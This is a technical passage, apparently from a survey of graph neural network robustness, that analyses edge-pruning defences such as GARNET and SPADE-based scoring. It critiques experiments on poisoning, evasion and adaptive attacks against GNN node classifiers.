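This reasoning skips a step. If the eigenvectors vary little, the numerators are all small, but one can still be many times another, and such differences affect the ranking. In the example, the truncated numerators are 0 for some edges and 0.083 for others.

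The full effective resistances, by contrast, vary only between 0.25 and 0.40, and there is a better argument for why. Von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, prove that in many large graphs

$$R_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{d_i} + \frac{1}{d_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. Most of the resistance arises where the current leaves the first node and enters the second. In between there are so many routes that it flows almost freely. Even on the eight-node base graph, the formula gives 0.50, 0.39 and 0.29 where the true values are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.25. If most nodes in a kNN graph have similar degrees, their resistances will be similar too.

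Von Luxburg and colleagues present this as a problem because it makes effective resistance useless as a measure of distance in such graphs. They found that about 1,000 nodes are often enough to produce the effect, and that it gets stronger when the points have more dimensions. The effect is convenient for GARNET, which can drop the numerator because it contains almost no information.

The result has two conditions. First, degrees must grow with the size of the graph, at least like $\log n$. Rupchin and Mucha (2026), in *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs*, studied graphs that link random points on a two-dimensional surface if they are close enough. When these graphs were sparse, resistances still depended clearly on the distance between the points. The proof that this dependence vanishes requires degrees that grow faster than $\log n$. GARNET's values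 of *k* are roughly three to seven times the natural logarithm of $n$, so it is unclear which case applies, although its embeddings have 50 or 500 dimensions instead of two.

Second, the graph must not have a severe bottleneck. If only a few edges connect two communities, all the current between them has to pass through these edges, so their resistance is high whatever the node degrees are. The exact ratio would give these edges a higher score, but the simplified rule would not, so it is more likely to delete them. This is probably an advantage when the edges are adversarial, but it also puts genuine ones at risk, such as a citation between two distant fields.

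### What is left of the graphical model

The simplified rule keeps an edge if one of its nodes is among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other and the distance between them is below a fixed limit. It uses no precision matrix, determinant or eigenvectors of the base graph, so someone could have proposed it without knowing about graphical models.

A distance limit can still be connected to the objective. If every edge had the same resistance $c$, the derivative would be $c - \|V_i - V_j\|^2/r$, and pruning by its sign would be the same as setting a limit of $\gamma' = rc$ on $\|V_i - V_j\|^2$. But as we saw, this limit would be far too high to remove any edges from Cora's base graph, so we can't use the model to set the limit either. The model gives some reason to remove long edges, but the user has to choose the limit.

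A single distance limit also brings back a problem that nearest-neighbour graphs avoid. Von Luxburg notes that a fixed radius is hard to choose when some regions are much denser than others, because one that suits a dense region leaves nodes in a sparse region nearly unconnected. If a node loses all its edges, the backbone can classify it only from its own features.

GARNET's embedding adds another difficulty. In the idealised two-community case from the previous section, a node with one link was closer to a poorly connected node in the other community than to its own community's hub. Any limit that removes an edge to that poorly connected node also removes an edge to the hub. The exact ratio would not obviously do better here, because hubs have low resistances, which lower their edges' scores further.

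### How much pruning helps

In their ablation test, Deng and colleagues trained the backbone on both the unpruned and the pruned base graph. Pruning added about two points of accuracy. The whole procedure raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 11 points under Nettack and by almost 18 under Metattack, so most of the benefit evidently comes from rebuilding the graph.

They also tried five thresholds between 0.001 and 0.1, using Nettack with one changed edge per target. A poor choice cost up to three points of adversarial accuracy. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that a badly chosen threshold can cancel the gain from pruning. (With $r = 50$, the value at which the derivative changes sign, $1/r = 0.02$, lies inside the range they tried.)

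The best threshold depends on whether one uses the full ratio or the simplified rule, and Deng and colleagues publish their choices in configuration files instead of giving a formula. Choosing a threshold for a new graph by adversarial accuracy is difficult because it requires attacked data with known labels, and a defender usually doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the graph, let alone how.

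Because the implementation uses the simplified rule, the reported gains are evidence for a distance limit more than for the graphical model. A stronger test of the model would compare the full ratio with the distance limit, with the same number of edges removed. It would also help to compare both with a smaller *k*, which removes each node's longest links instead of the longest links overall. The distance limit discards many of the edges that a larger *k* adds, which may explain why the choice of *k* made so little difference to accuracy.

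### Is the pruning a form of spectral sparsification?

Spectral sparsification replaces a dense graph with a sparse one that behaves almost identically. If $L$ is the Laplacian of the dense graph and $\tilde L$ that of the sparse one, the requirement is that, for every assignment $x$ of numbers to the nodes and some small $\varepsilon$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x^\top L x \;\le\; x^\top \tilde L x \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,x^\top L x$$

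The standard method, from *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, samples edges with probability proportional to their leverage scores $w_{ij}R_{ij}$, then reweights the sampled edges to make up for the missing ones. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, on the order of $n \log n$ edges are enough.

Cheng and colleagues state a theorem that one can maximise the graphical-model objective by pruning edges with a low ratio of effective resistance to data distance, and that this is equivalent to spectral sparsification of the dense nearest-neighbour graph. The proof computes the same derivative as before but gives each edge the weight $w_{ij} = 1/\|V_i - V_j\|^2$ (with SAGMAN's own embedding in place of $V$). The ratio then becomes

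$$\frac{R_{ij}}{\|V_i - V_j\|^2} = w_{ij}R_{ij}$$

which is the leverage score. Feng had already made this observation in 2021, although he described his own method as the reverse, a spectral *densification* that adds edges with high scores.

These weights solve the problem of scale, because the derivative is now negative exactly when the leverage score is below $1/r$. For a graph the size of Cora's base graph, the average score is between 0.033 and 0.067 and $1/r$ is 0.02, so the theoretical threshold would fall in a sensible range and would be worth trying in GARNET.

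The proof of the claimed equivalence shows only that the two procedures rank edges by the same number. It does not establish that a single round of pruning maximises the objective, or that deleting the lowest-ranked edges produces a sparsifier. For example, if every pair of $n$ nodes shares an edge of equal weight, all the leverage scores are $2/n$, so a threshold keeps every edge or none. Random sampling instead keeps a sparse subset of the edges and increases their weights.

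A true sparsifier would also be the wrong goal for a purifier. Let $x$ be 1 on one group of nodes and 0 on the rest. Then $x^\top L x$ is the total weight of the edges that leave the group, and a sparsifier has to preserve it almost exactly. In the example, seven edges cross between the groups. The best possible result of pruning is the clean graph, which has no crossing edges and therefore cannot be a sparsifier of the base graph for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

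With the theorem's weights and GARNET's embedding, the crossing edges in the example have leverage scores of 0.14 to 0.19, and the genuine edges have scores of 0.33 to 0.67. The ranking is right again, but the gap is much narrower than the gap in distance. If we sampled edges in proportion to these scores, about 15% of the sampled edges would cross between the groups.

The sparsifier that Cheng and colleagues use serves a different purpose from a purifier. It divides the nearest-neighbour graph into clusters with low internal resistance, thins out the edges inside each cluster, and keeps the edges between clusters because these matter most for the spectrum. That suits SAGMAN, which needs a small graph with faithful distances, but on a homophilic graph under attack, the edges between clusters are the ones a purifier should treat as most suspicious.

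## Pruning the original graph with a trained network's distortions

GARNET discards the given edges before any network trains on them. A second group of purification methods first trains a GNN on the given graph, then deletes the edges whose endpoints are far apart in the network's embedding space. These methods add no new edges.

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, proposes a version with four steps:

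1. Train a GNN on the given graph and record each node's vector in the last hidden layer.
2. Build a kNN graph from these vectors. This is the output graph, and the given graph is the input graph.
3. Score every edge of the input graph by how much the network stretches it.
4. Delete a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores, and use the pruned graph as the GNN's new input.

A GNN averages over neighbours, which should bring linked nodes closer together. An edge that is still long afterwards looks out of place, at least in a homophilic graph. (It's easy to mix up the direction with GARNET's, which prunes edges with a *low* distortion ratio.)

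Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) devised the score in *SPADE*, a few years before this use, to measure a trained model's robustness using only its inputs and outputs. They tested it on image classifiers.

### Distance mapping distortion

The distance mapping distortion (DMD) of two nodes $p$ and $q$ is

$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{d_Y(p,q)}{d_X(p,q)}$$

where $d_X$ is their distance in the input graph and $d_Y$ their distance in the output graph. A value above 1 means that the model moves the two nodes apart. Both distances are effective resistances. Shortest paths would be the more obvious choice, but finding the largest DMD would then require the shortest path between every pair of nodes, while resistances allow a shortcut through eigenvectors.

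The input graph in this example is the attacked eight-node graph, where the adversarial edge 4–5 joins the two groups. A trained network might output a graph with the same two groups joined by edge 1–8 instead.

Any two nodes in a fully connected group of four have a resistance of 0.5. The bridge doesn't affect this, because current that crossed it would have to come back the same way. So every edge within a group has a DMD of 0.5/0.5 = 1.

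The edge 4–5 is the only route between its ends in the input graph, so its input resistance is 1. In the output graph, current from 4 to 5 crosses the first group to node 1 (resistance 0.5), then the bridge 1–8 (1), then the second group to node 5 (0.5), for a total of 2. So the edge 4–5 has a DMD of 2/1 = 2, the highest of any pair in the graph.

In the output graph, the ends of the adversarial edge are four times as far apart as the ends of a genuine edge. Dividing by the input distance halves that ratio, because the adversarial edge is the only bridge between two groups and so has the highest resistance an edge can have. The edge still stands out, but the division makes detection somewhat harder, since attackers often join distant regions of a graph and such edges have a large input distance.

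### The SPADE score

Checking every pair of nodes is too slow on a large graph, so Cheng and colleagues look for an upper bound on the largest DMD. Let $L_X$ and $L_Y$ be the Laplacians of the input and output graphs, and let $e_{pq}$ be the vector with 1 at node $p$, −1 at node $q$ and 0 elsewhere. One can read this vector as a unit of current that enters at $p$ and leaves at $q$. Then

$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{e_{pq}^\top L_Y^+\, e_{pq}}{e_{pq}^\top L_X^+\, e_{pq}}$$

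where $L^+$ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a Laplacian has. The proof then allows any pattern of currents that adds up to zero, instead of only those with one entry and one exit. The maximum can only rise, and for connected graphs the new maximum is exactly the largest eigenvalue of $L_Y^+ L_X$. Cheng and colleagues call this eigenvalue the model's SPADE score:

$$\max_{p \ne q}\,\gamma(p,q) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(L_Y^+ L_X)$$

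They also describe the score as an upper bound on the model's best Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ such that no output distance exceeds $K$ times the matching input distance. For a finite set of nodes with these distances, that constant is the largest DMD, so the two statements are equivalent.

The eigenvectors come from the generalised eigenvalue problem $L_X v = \lambda L_Y v$. The largest $\lambda$ is also the largest possible value of

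$$\frac{v^\top L_X v}{v^\top L_Y v} = \frac{\sum_{\text{input edges}} (v_i - v_j)^2}{\sum_{\text{output edges}} (v_i - v_j)^2}$$

The leading eigenvector therefore assigns numbers to the nodes so that they differ as much as possible across input edges relative to output edges. In the example, it gives 1 to node 4, 0.69 to nodes 2 and 3, and 0.38 to node 1. Nodes 5 to 8 get the same values with negative signs, from −1 at node 5 to −0.38 at node 8. The two sums are 5.53 and 2.11. Their ratio, 2.62, is the SPADE score, while the largest DMD is 2.

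To score single edges, Cheng and colleagues take the $r$ leading eigenvectors, scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and use the results as coordinates for the nodes. The edge SPADE score is the squared distance between the edge's two ends:

$$\text{SPADE}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k \big(v_k(p) - v_k(q)\big)^2$$

With $r = 1$ and the scaling above, the example gives these values:

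| Input edges | Number | DMD | Edge SPADE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adversarial edge 4–5 | 1 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 or 4 with 2 or 3, and 5 or 8 with 6 or 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2–3 and 6–7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The adversarial edge comes first by a factor of ten. Deleting one edge of the 13 restores the clean graph.

The table also shows that DMD alone does not determine the edge score, since edges with the same DMD get scores from 0 to 1.0. Cheng and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to the cube of the DMD when an edge aligns with a single leading eigenvector. Their proof arrives at $\alpha_k^2\beta_k^2\lambda_k^3$, where $\lambda_k$ is approximately the DMD, and treats the other two factors as constants. But $\alpha_k^2$ is the edge's input resistance, which varies from edge to edge, and $\beta_k$ depends on the scaling of the eigenvectors. With the common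 scaling $v_k^\top L_Y v_k = 1$, $\beta_k^2$ is $1/\lambda_k$, and the score becomes the input resistance times the *square* of the DMD. The extra factor of resistance probably helps a purifier, because it partly offsets how much dividing by input resistance lowers the DMD of bridges.

The scores worked as intended on image classifiers. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs to make it robust, lowered the SPADE score of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 432 to 79 at the strongest level in the comparison. For the ordinary classifier, the ends of the 100 highest-scoring input edges were an average of 11.4 steps apart in the output graph, compared with 6.8 steps for 100 random edges.

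However, these experiments show that the score finds places where a model is sensitive. Edge pruning requires it to find bad edges, and a model can also be sensitive at a genuine edge. In handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues found that 4s and 9s lay close together in the input graph and far apart in the output graph, and they count this as poor robustness, although a classifier is supposed to separate 4s from 9s. Likewise, a GNN that works well will stretch every edge between two classes, whether or not an attacker added it. Such edges are a minority on a homophilic graph, but on a heterophilic graph like Squirrel, the rule would presumably delete many genuine edges.

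### When the output graph falls apart

The bound holds only if the output graph is connected, or keeps a path between every pair of nodes that the input graph connects. If the network separates the two groups completely, the output graph has no path from node 4 to node 5, so their resistance and DMD are infinite. The pattern that gives 1 to one group and −1 to the other has no jumps across output edges, so the ratio of the two sums has a zero denominator.

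Software may not report an error, because a pseudoinverse assigns zero to the directions it cannot invert. If the output graph consists of the two groups with no bridge, the formula with $L_Y^+$ gives edge 4–5 an output "distance" of 0.375 and thus a DMD of 0.375, while the edges within the groups still have a DMD of 1. Edge 4–5 therefore looks like the safest edge in the graph, even though the network has separated its endpoints the most.

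Cheng and colleagues choose *k* large enough to keep the graphs connected. They left some of the most strongly trained CIFAR-10 models out of their comparison because those models' output graphs were not connected at *k* = 10 or 20. Another remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $L_Y$, which makes it invertible. Adding 0.01 times the identity gives edge 4–5 a distance of about 50. The exact value is arbitrary, but the edge correctly ranks first.

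This problem isn't rare for GNNs, and it's most likely when the network has learned its task well. A classifier's hidden layer tends to gather each class into its own cluster, and a kNN graph of well-separated clusters easily splits into disconnected pieces. Wang doesn't report the value of *k*, the number of eigenvectors or any check for connectedness, so it's hard to tell how this affected the results on real data.

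### Wang's experiment on CiteSeer

Wang tested the procedure on CiteSeer with a two-layer GCN that had 64 hidden units, using the standard public split into training, validation and test nodes. Pruning removed the 20% of edges with the highest SPADE scores, or roughly 900 of about 4,550.

For the attack, Wang trained a GCN on the original graph and used its first hidden layer as an embedding. Each correctly classified test node then got a new edge to the nearest node of another class that it wasn't already linked to. This continued until the budget ran out. Wang added the same edges to the original graph and to the pruned one, and ran the already trained GCN for each graph without retraining, which makes this an evasion attack. Test accuracy was as follows, in percent:

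| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| 15% or more | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The last row covers budgets of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which all gave the same result because the attack ran out of edges to add. It could find only 678, or 14.9% of the original number of edges. The GCN classified almost the same number of test nodes correctly (68.4% of 1,000), so the attack evidently stops at about one edge per target.

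Wang concludes that the pruning substantially improves robustness, but the unpruned graph gives higher accuracy with no attack and under the 5% and 10% attacks. Under the strongest attack, the pruned graph leads by 0.1 points, which is one test paper. Accuracy on the pruned graph barely changes under attack, but the same would be true of a classifier that gives every paper the same label, and a defender needs accuracy under attack to be high. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, as much as the worst attack lowered accuracy on the unpruned graph.

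Even this tie is probably too kind to the method, because of how the experiment worked:

- Wang pruned the clean graph and added the adversarial edges afterwards. The pruning never had a chance to remove a single adversarial edge, so the experiment doesn't test purification in the usual sense. It tests whether a GCN on a thinner graph reacts less to new edges.
- The attack used the hidden layer of the GCN trained on the *unpruned* graph. It was a white-box attack on one network and a transferred attack on the other.
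- Wang reports the best test accuracy over 200 epochs of training instead of choosing the epoch on the validation nodes. This inflates the figures, and differences of a few tenths of a point lose what little meaning they had. (Wang leaves a validation-based rule to future work.)
- There is no comparison with deleting a random 20% of the edges, which might also make a GCN less sensitive to new ones.

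The introduction promises three architectures and three datasets (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), but the results cover one GCN on CiteSeer.

The order of pruning and attack also matters because the attack links each target to a node close to it in the first hidden layer. In a two-layer GCN, the pruning method builds its output graph from that same layer. The new edges therefore join nodes that are near each other in the output graph, so they tend to have a low DMD. If Wang had attacked before pruning, the rule would likely have kept most of the adversarial edges and deleted genuine ones instead.

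This choice of edges may also explain why the attack is so weak, since a neighbour with a similar hidden vector adds little that could change the target's prediction.

### Scores on the raw input graph

The research group that introduced SPADE raises a more basic doubt. In their later work on SAGMAN, Cheng and colleagues wanted to score how stable a GNN's output is at each node by averaging the edge scores over the node's neighbours. Using the given graph as the input graph, as Wang does, didn't work, though it was the obvious approach.

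They tried this with a GCN on Cora. They picked the 1% of nodes with the lowest scores ("stable") and the 1% with the highest ("unstable"), attacked them with Nettack, and measured the cosine similarity between each node's output before and after the attack. A stable node should stay close to 1. Each cell gives the similarity for the stable nodes and then for the unstable ones:

| Input graph | Nettack level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
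|---|---|---|---|
| The given graph | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| SAGMAN's rebuilt graph | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.81 |

The ranking is backwards on the given graph, where the nodes labelled stable changed more than those labelled unstable, but it is correct on SAGMAN's rebuilt graph. SAGMAN builds that graph by combining the Laplacian's eigenvectors with the node features, linking nearest neighbours, and sparsifying the result by effective resistance.

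Plain kNN graphs, which link nearest neighbours but skip the last step, weren't enough. With these graphs, stable and unstable nodes both came out at 0.89 under DICE (an attack that links nodes with different labels and unlinks nodes with the same label) and at 0.96 under random feature noise.

Cheng and colleagues say the method fails because it assumes its input lies near a low-dimensional surface, which may not be true of a raw graph with its features. The denominator of the DMD may also contribute. A node with only one link has an edge of resistance 1, the maximum, which lowers its DMD and makes it look stable. But adding one edge changes the average over that node's neighbours far more than it would for a node with twenty links.

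Wang's procedure uses a raw input graph and a plain kNN output graph, both of which failed in SAGMAN's tests. Its edge ranking therefore needs to be checked, and Wang's experiment doesn't do this. SAGMAN's tests don't quite refute the procedure, because the comparison in the table covers about 25 nodes at each extreme and ranks nodes by how much their outputs move, whereas Wang ranks edges in order to delete them.

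With the rebuilt graph, the scores do seem to identify vulnerable nodes. When Cheng and colleagues used SAGMAN to choose 40 targets on Cora, Nettack made the GCN misclassify 97.5% of them, compared with 72.5% of the targets from Nettack's standard selection. The gap was smaller on Pubmed, 82.5% against 75%. The scores separate nodes less clearly away from the extremes. In a Pubmed test with strong feature noise, the average change in the output (measured by KL divergence) was 0.43 for the most stable fifth of the nodes, 0.56 for the middle three fifths and 0.59 for the least stable fifth.

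### Adding edges instead of deleting them

SAGMAN adds edges to the original graph rather than using its better scores to prune it. The added edges are those that run between the sparsifier's clusters. Cheng and colleagues considered replacing the original graph altogether, but expected the much denser rebuilt graph to lower accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues explain the benefit of adding edges by the large effect of such bridges on the spectrum. The added edges may also help for a simpler reason. Misclassifying a node with more neighbours takes more adversarial edges, as the toy GCN in the first section showed, and the inserted edges come from a graph that links nodes with similar positions and features.

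The defence targets evasion attacks. Cheng and colleagues compared it on CiteSeer with GOOD-AT, a defence from Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, that combines adversarial training with the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. These are error rates in percent:

| Edges changed | GCN alone | GOOD-AT | SAGMAN | GOOD-AT and SAGMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
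| 25 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| 219 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| 550 | 43.0 | 29.2 | 28.4 | 27.0 |

The undefended GCN loses more than 13 points between the smallest and the largest budget, while SAGMAN loses 0.3. The version of CiteSeer that Cheng and colleagues list has 3,668 edges, so 550 changes are about 15%. Wang's attack was milder, since an undefended GCN lost only 2.2 points at almost the same perturbation ratio.

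The results against Nettack are even more striking, perhaps suspiciously so. Cheng and colleagues attacked the nodes that SAGMAN rated most unstable. For the top 20% on Cora, the attack raised the undefended GCN's error rate from 2% to 92%, but with the inserted edges the error rate stayed at 8%. With those edges, the attack had no measurable effect on Cora at any target-group size. On CiteSeer, it raised the error rate for the top 20% from 8% to 28% with the inserted edges, compared with 3% to 85% for the undefended GCN.

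When a strong attack has no effect, it's often because the attack wasn't aimed at the model being tested. A test in which the attacker knows about the inserted edges would be much more convincing. Also, Cheng and colleagues picked the unstable nodes separately in each graph, so the error rates with and without the defense may be for different nodes.

None of this applies directly to poisoning. If a graph already contains adversarial edges, one would look for them among the edges that bridge clusters, and adding more such edges could strengthen the attack.

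### Scoring edges with a poisoned network

The second branch has its most serious problem with poisoning. It needs a trained network to decide which edges are bad, but it has to train that network on the graph that contains them.

The damage arises in two ways. One is that averaging mixes the features of linked nodes, which makes the two ends of an adversarial edge more similar. In the extreme case of two nodes with no other links, a GCN layer gives both the same vector, so no score based on the distance between their vectors can flag the edge.

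A less extreme case turns the ranking upside down. Suppose node $t$ belongs to class A and has one genuine neighbour, $u$, which has no other links. Every node in class A has feature 1 and every node in class B has feature −1. The attacker links $t$ to three nodes of class B, which is Nettack's usual budget for such a node. Each of the three sits in its own fully connected group of four. With $W = 1$ and no nonlinear function, one GCN layer gives

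$$t:\; \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} - \frac{3}{5} \approx -0.08, \qquad u:\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.82$$

and about −0.67 for each of the three attackers' nodes. In the hidden layer, $t$ is now 0.90 away from its genuine neighbour and only 0.59 away from the adversarial ones. A rule that deletes the most stretched edges would start with the genuine edge.

These numbers follow from how a targeted attack works. A successful attack moves the target's representation into the wrong class, which makes the target's genuine edges look more distorted than the adversarial ones. The score is therefore most reliable for attacks that failed, or for nodes with enough genuine neighbours to keep their representations in the right class, like node 4 in the eight-node example.

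The other way is through the weights. In Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack experiment, a GCN with poisoned weights misclassified nearly half of the nodes even on the clean graph. Such a network can't reliably identify which edges join nodes that shouldn't be connected.

A defender could avoid this circularity by training the scoring network on the features alone. An attack on the edges then can't affect the network, but the method becomes a learned variant of GCN-Jaccard and depends just as much on informative features. A clean copy of the graph from before the attack would also solve the problem, though a defender who had one could simply compare the two graphs and examine the new edges. Repeated pruning and retraining might help if the first round removes more bad edges than good ones, but would probably make things worse otherwise.

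It might also help to examine both the lowest and the highest DMD scores. *SALMAN* (2025), which applies DMD to language models, uses both. An adversarial edge whose ends the network has merged should have an unusually low DMD, so a rule that deletes only high-scoring edges will miss it. But genuine edges inside a tight cluster can also have a low DMD.

### Setting aside whole nodes

The closest thing to a test under poisoning comes from a related method that works on nodes. Wang (2024), in *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning*, averages the edge scores around each node, sets aside the 5% of nodes with the highest averages, and trains the GNN on the rest of the graph. The method then labels the excluded nodes from their neighbours. Its input graph is a kNN graph of the raw features, which an attack on edges can't alter, so at least one of the two graphs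 it compares is clean.

Wang includes the control that the edge-pruning experiment lacks. On Cora after Metattack, averaged over three kinds of GNN, accuracy was 62.9% with no defence and 70.9% after setting aside the most unstable 5% of nodes. It was 62.2% after setting aside a random 5% and 60.0% after setting aside stable nodes. The choice of nodes clearly matters here, which is the best evidence so far that these scores contain useful information about an attacked graph.

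Across twelve combinations of dataset, network and attack, the method averaged 67.4% accuracy, against 56.8% with no defence, 63.3% for Jaccard filtering and 52.8% for truncated SVD. Jaccard filtering did better with a GCN on Cora after Metattack, reaching 71.5% against the method's 66.5%. The method also lowered that GCN's accuracy on the clean graph from 82.5% to 77.1%.

There are two reasons for caution. Without a defense, the three kinds of network average 62.9% on Cora under Metattack in the experiment with the controls, but only 56.0% in the main comparison. This 6.9-point gap is nearly as large as the eight-point gain. Second, Wang obtains the hidden vectors by running the model "in its standard (benign) setting". If that means a network trained on the clean graph, the method relies on a graph that a defender against poisoning doesn't have.

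## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Nearly all the accuracy figures for GARNET come from attacks computed against an undefended surrogate model. They measure how well the defence withstands one kind of damage, but not how badly it can fail.

An attack may not find the most damaging graph possible within its budget, so a model's accuracy under that attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. The bound can be very loose if the attack was designed against a different model.

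The Jaccard filter, for example, does well against Nettack, but an attacker who knows its rule can choose nodes that share a word or two with the target. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to build a first working attack of this kind. The node pairs it changed belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter hardly restricted the attacker.

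### Seven defences under adaptive attack

That attack was part of the most thorough study of the problem. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type and tested seven of them, usually the most cited of each type. They made the selection before running any experiments and reported every result. Three of the seven are the Jaccard filter, truncated SVD and Pro-GNN. The other four leave the graph alone and change the network or its training:

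- GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar hidden vectors.
- RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector.
- GRAND trains on randomly altered features.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

The tests covered poisoning and evasion, each with global and targeted attacks, on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned them to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. They counted only the strongest attack they found at each budget.

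To summarise a global attack in one number, they plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Once the curve drops below that line, throwing the graph away is the better defence. For targeted attacks they used the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, which is the basis for their conclusion that earlier robustness estimates were about 40% too high. (The figure refers to areas, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points.)

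Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers reported. The comparison may overstate the defences' robustness, because many researchers have refined attacks on the GCN for years, while the attacks on the defences were mostly first attempts and stronger ones may well exist.

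Truncated SVD did worst, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Random guessing among the seven classes would get about 14%. A global attack that changed 2% of the edges, roughly 100, was enough to push accuracy below 24%. The version of Cora-ML in these tests has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and 1,433 features, the same as the Cora graph on which Deng and colleagues tested GARNET.

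The general method is to find the part of the defence that stops ordinary attacks, replace it with a smoother approximation while searching for harmful edges, and then measure the damage on the unmodified defence. A first version of the attack on SVD took about three days. The attack on Pro-GNN required several tricks, none of which was enough alone.

The successful attacks also differed from each other, so no single fixed attack would have exposed all the weaknesses. Adding edges to nodes with many links helped against SVD, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than any attack designed for another model.

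### A step without usable gradients

Deng and colleagues say they didn't optimise an attack against GARNET itself because building the kNN graph is not differentiable, which makes it difficult to optimise a loss through it. The difficulty is real, but it shouldn't be counted as protection.

The eight-node example shows why. Suppose the attacker links node 4 to one node of the other group, then to a second, and so on. With $r = 2$ and $k = 3$, GARNET's first phase gives these results:

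| Adversarial edges at node 4 | Squared distance from node 4 to its own group | Squared distance from node 4 to the nearest node of the other group | Edges between the groups in the base graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.288 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.220 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.121 | 3 |

The first three edges have no effect on the base graph, so the backbone trains on exactly the clean graph each time. An attacker who looks only at the final accuracy, or at the slope of the loss, learns nothing from them and may conclude that the defence is unbreakable. With the fourth edge, node 4's three nearest neighbours all belong to the wrong group. (A pruning limit of 0.1 on the squared distance would remove the three wrong edges, but also node 4's three genuine ones, leaving the node isolated.)

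The distances change at every step, so an attacker who tracks the difference between them can tell which edges bring node 4 closer to the other group long before the node's neighbours change.

The example also shows some real robustness, since GARNET withstood three bad edges at a node with only three good ones. The distances are the evidence for this, not the missing gradient.

The same problem arose in research on image classifiers. A kNN classifier labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images, and its output is also flat almost everywhere. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attacked such classifiers by replacing the hard cutoff between neighbours and non-neighbours with a smooth penalty on distances. They measured robustness by the average size of the change needed to alter the label.

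For a classifier of handwritten digits with $k = 5$, an earlier gradient attack needed an average change of 3.98 and an improved one needed only 3.09, so the earlier attack made the classifier look 29% more robust. For $k = 1$, an exact method found changes of 2.48, compared with 2.75 for the improved attack, so even the improved attack overestimated robustness by about 11%.

Sitawarin and Wagner also tested three defences that search for nearest neighbours inside a neural network. All three could appear robust under a weak attack, and none proved more robust than an adversarially trained network.

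An attack on GARNET would be harder to build than in the image case, where the attacker moves one point and the training images stay fixed. Adding an edge moves many nodes at once, and the attacker has to compute new eigenvectors to work out how they move. The search would therefore take more computation, but this doesn't show that it would fail.

### The LowBlow test on Cora

In place of an optimised attack, Deng and colleagues used LowBlow, Entezari and colleagues' attack on the dominant layers, on which both the SVD defence and GARNET rely. Deng and colleagues based their version on Metattack with a 20% perturbation ratio and used GPRGNN as the backbone. They ran it only on Cora because LowBlow needs all the eigenvectors, which takes too long on larger graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent:

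| | Clean graph | Metattack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN, no defence | 83.05 | 74.27 | 74.77 |
| Truncated SVD | 81.61 | 78.50 | 26.03 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.04 | 76.29 | 69.88 |
| GARNET | 82.67 | 81.34 | 77.71 |

GARNET has the highest accuracy under LowBlow, while both older low-rank defences do worse than no defence. The result for SVD is close to the 24% that Mujkanovic and colleagues reached with a different attack. GARNET therefore differs from the SVD defence in more than the sparsity of its matrix, because it withstands an attack that defeats the SVD defence.

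However, GARNET lost more than half of its advantage under LowBlow. It was 7.1 points more accurate than the undefended network under Metattack, but only 2.9 points under LowBlow. Its drop in accuracy from the clean graph rose from 1.3 points to 5.0, although LowBlow harmed the undefended network no more than Metattack did. LowBlow weakened GARNET merely by redirecting the changes towards the dominant layers, without searching for GARNET's weak points.

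LowBlow is also a poor substitute for an adaptive attack. It does not check which nodes become neighbours, which edges survive pruning, or what the backbone learns from the result. An attack can change the dominant layers a lot without moving any node towards the wrong class, and it can push a single target across a class boundary with little effect on the layers as a whole.

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the original design produces a dense matrix of fractional edge weights, which nobody could create by adding and deleting ordinary edges. Even with this extra freedom, it did less damage to the SVD defence in Entezari and colleagues' tests than the adaptive attack did with ordinary edge changes. An attack aimed at the right part of the spectrum can therefore still be far from the strongest.

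### Does a large k protect the neighbour graph?

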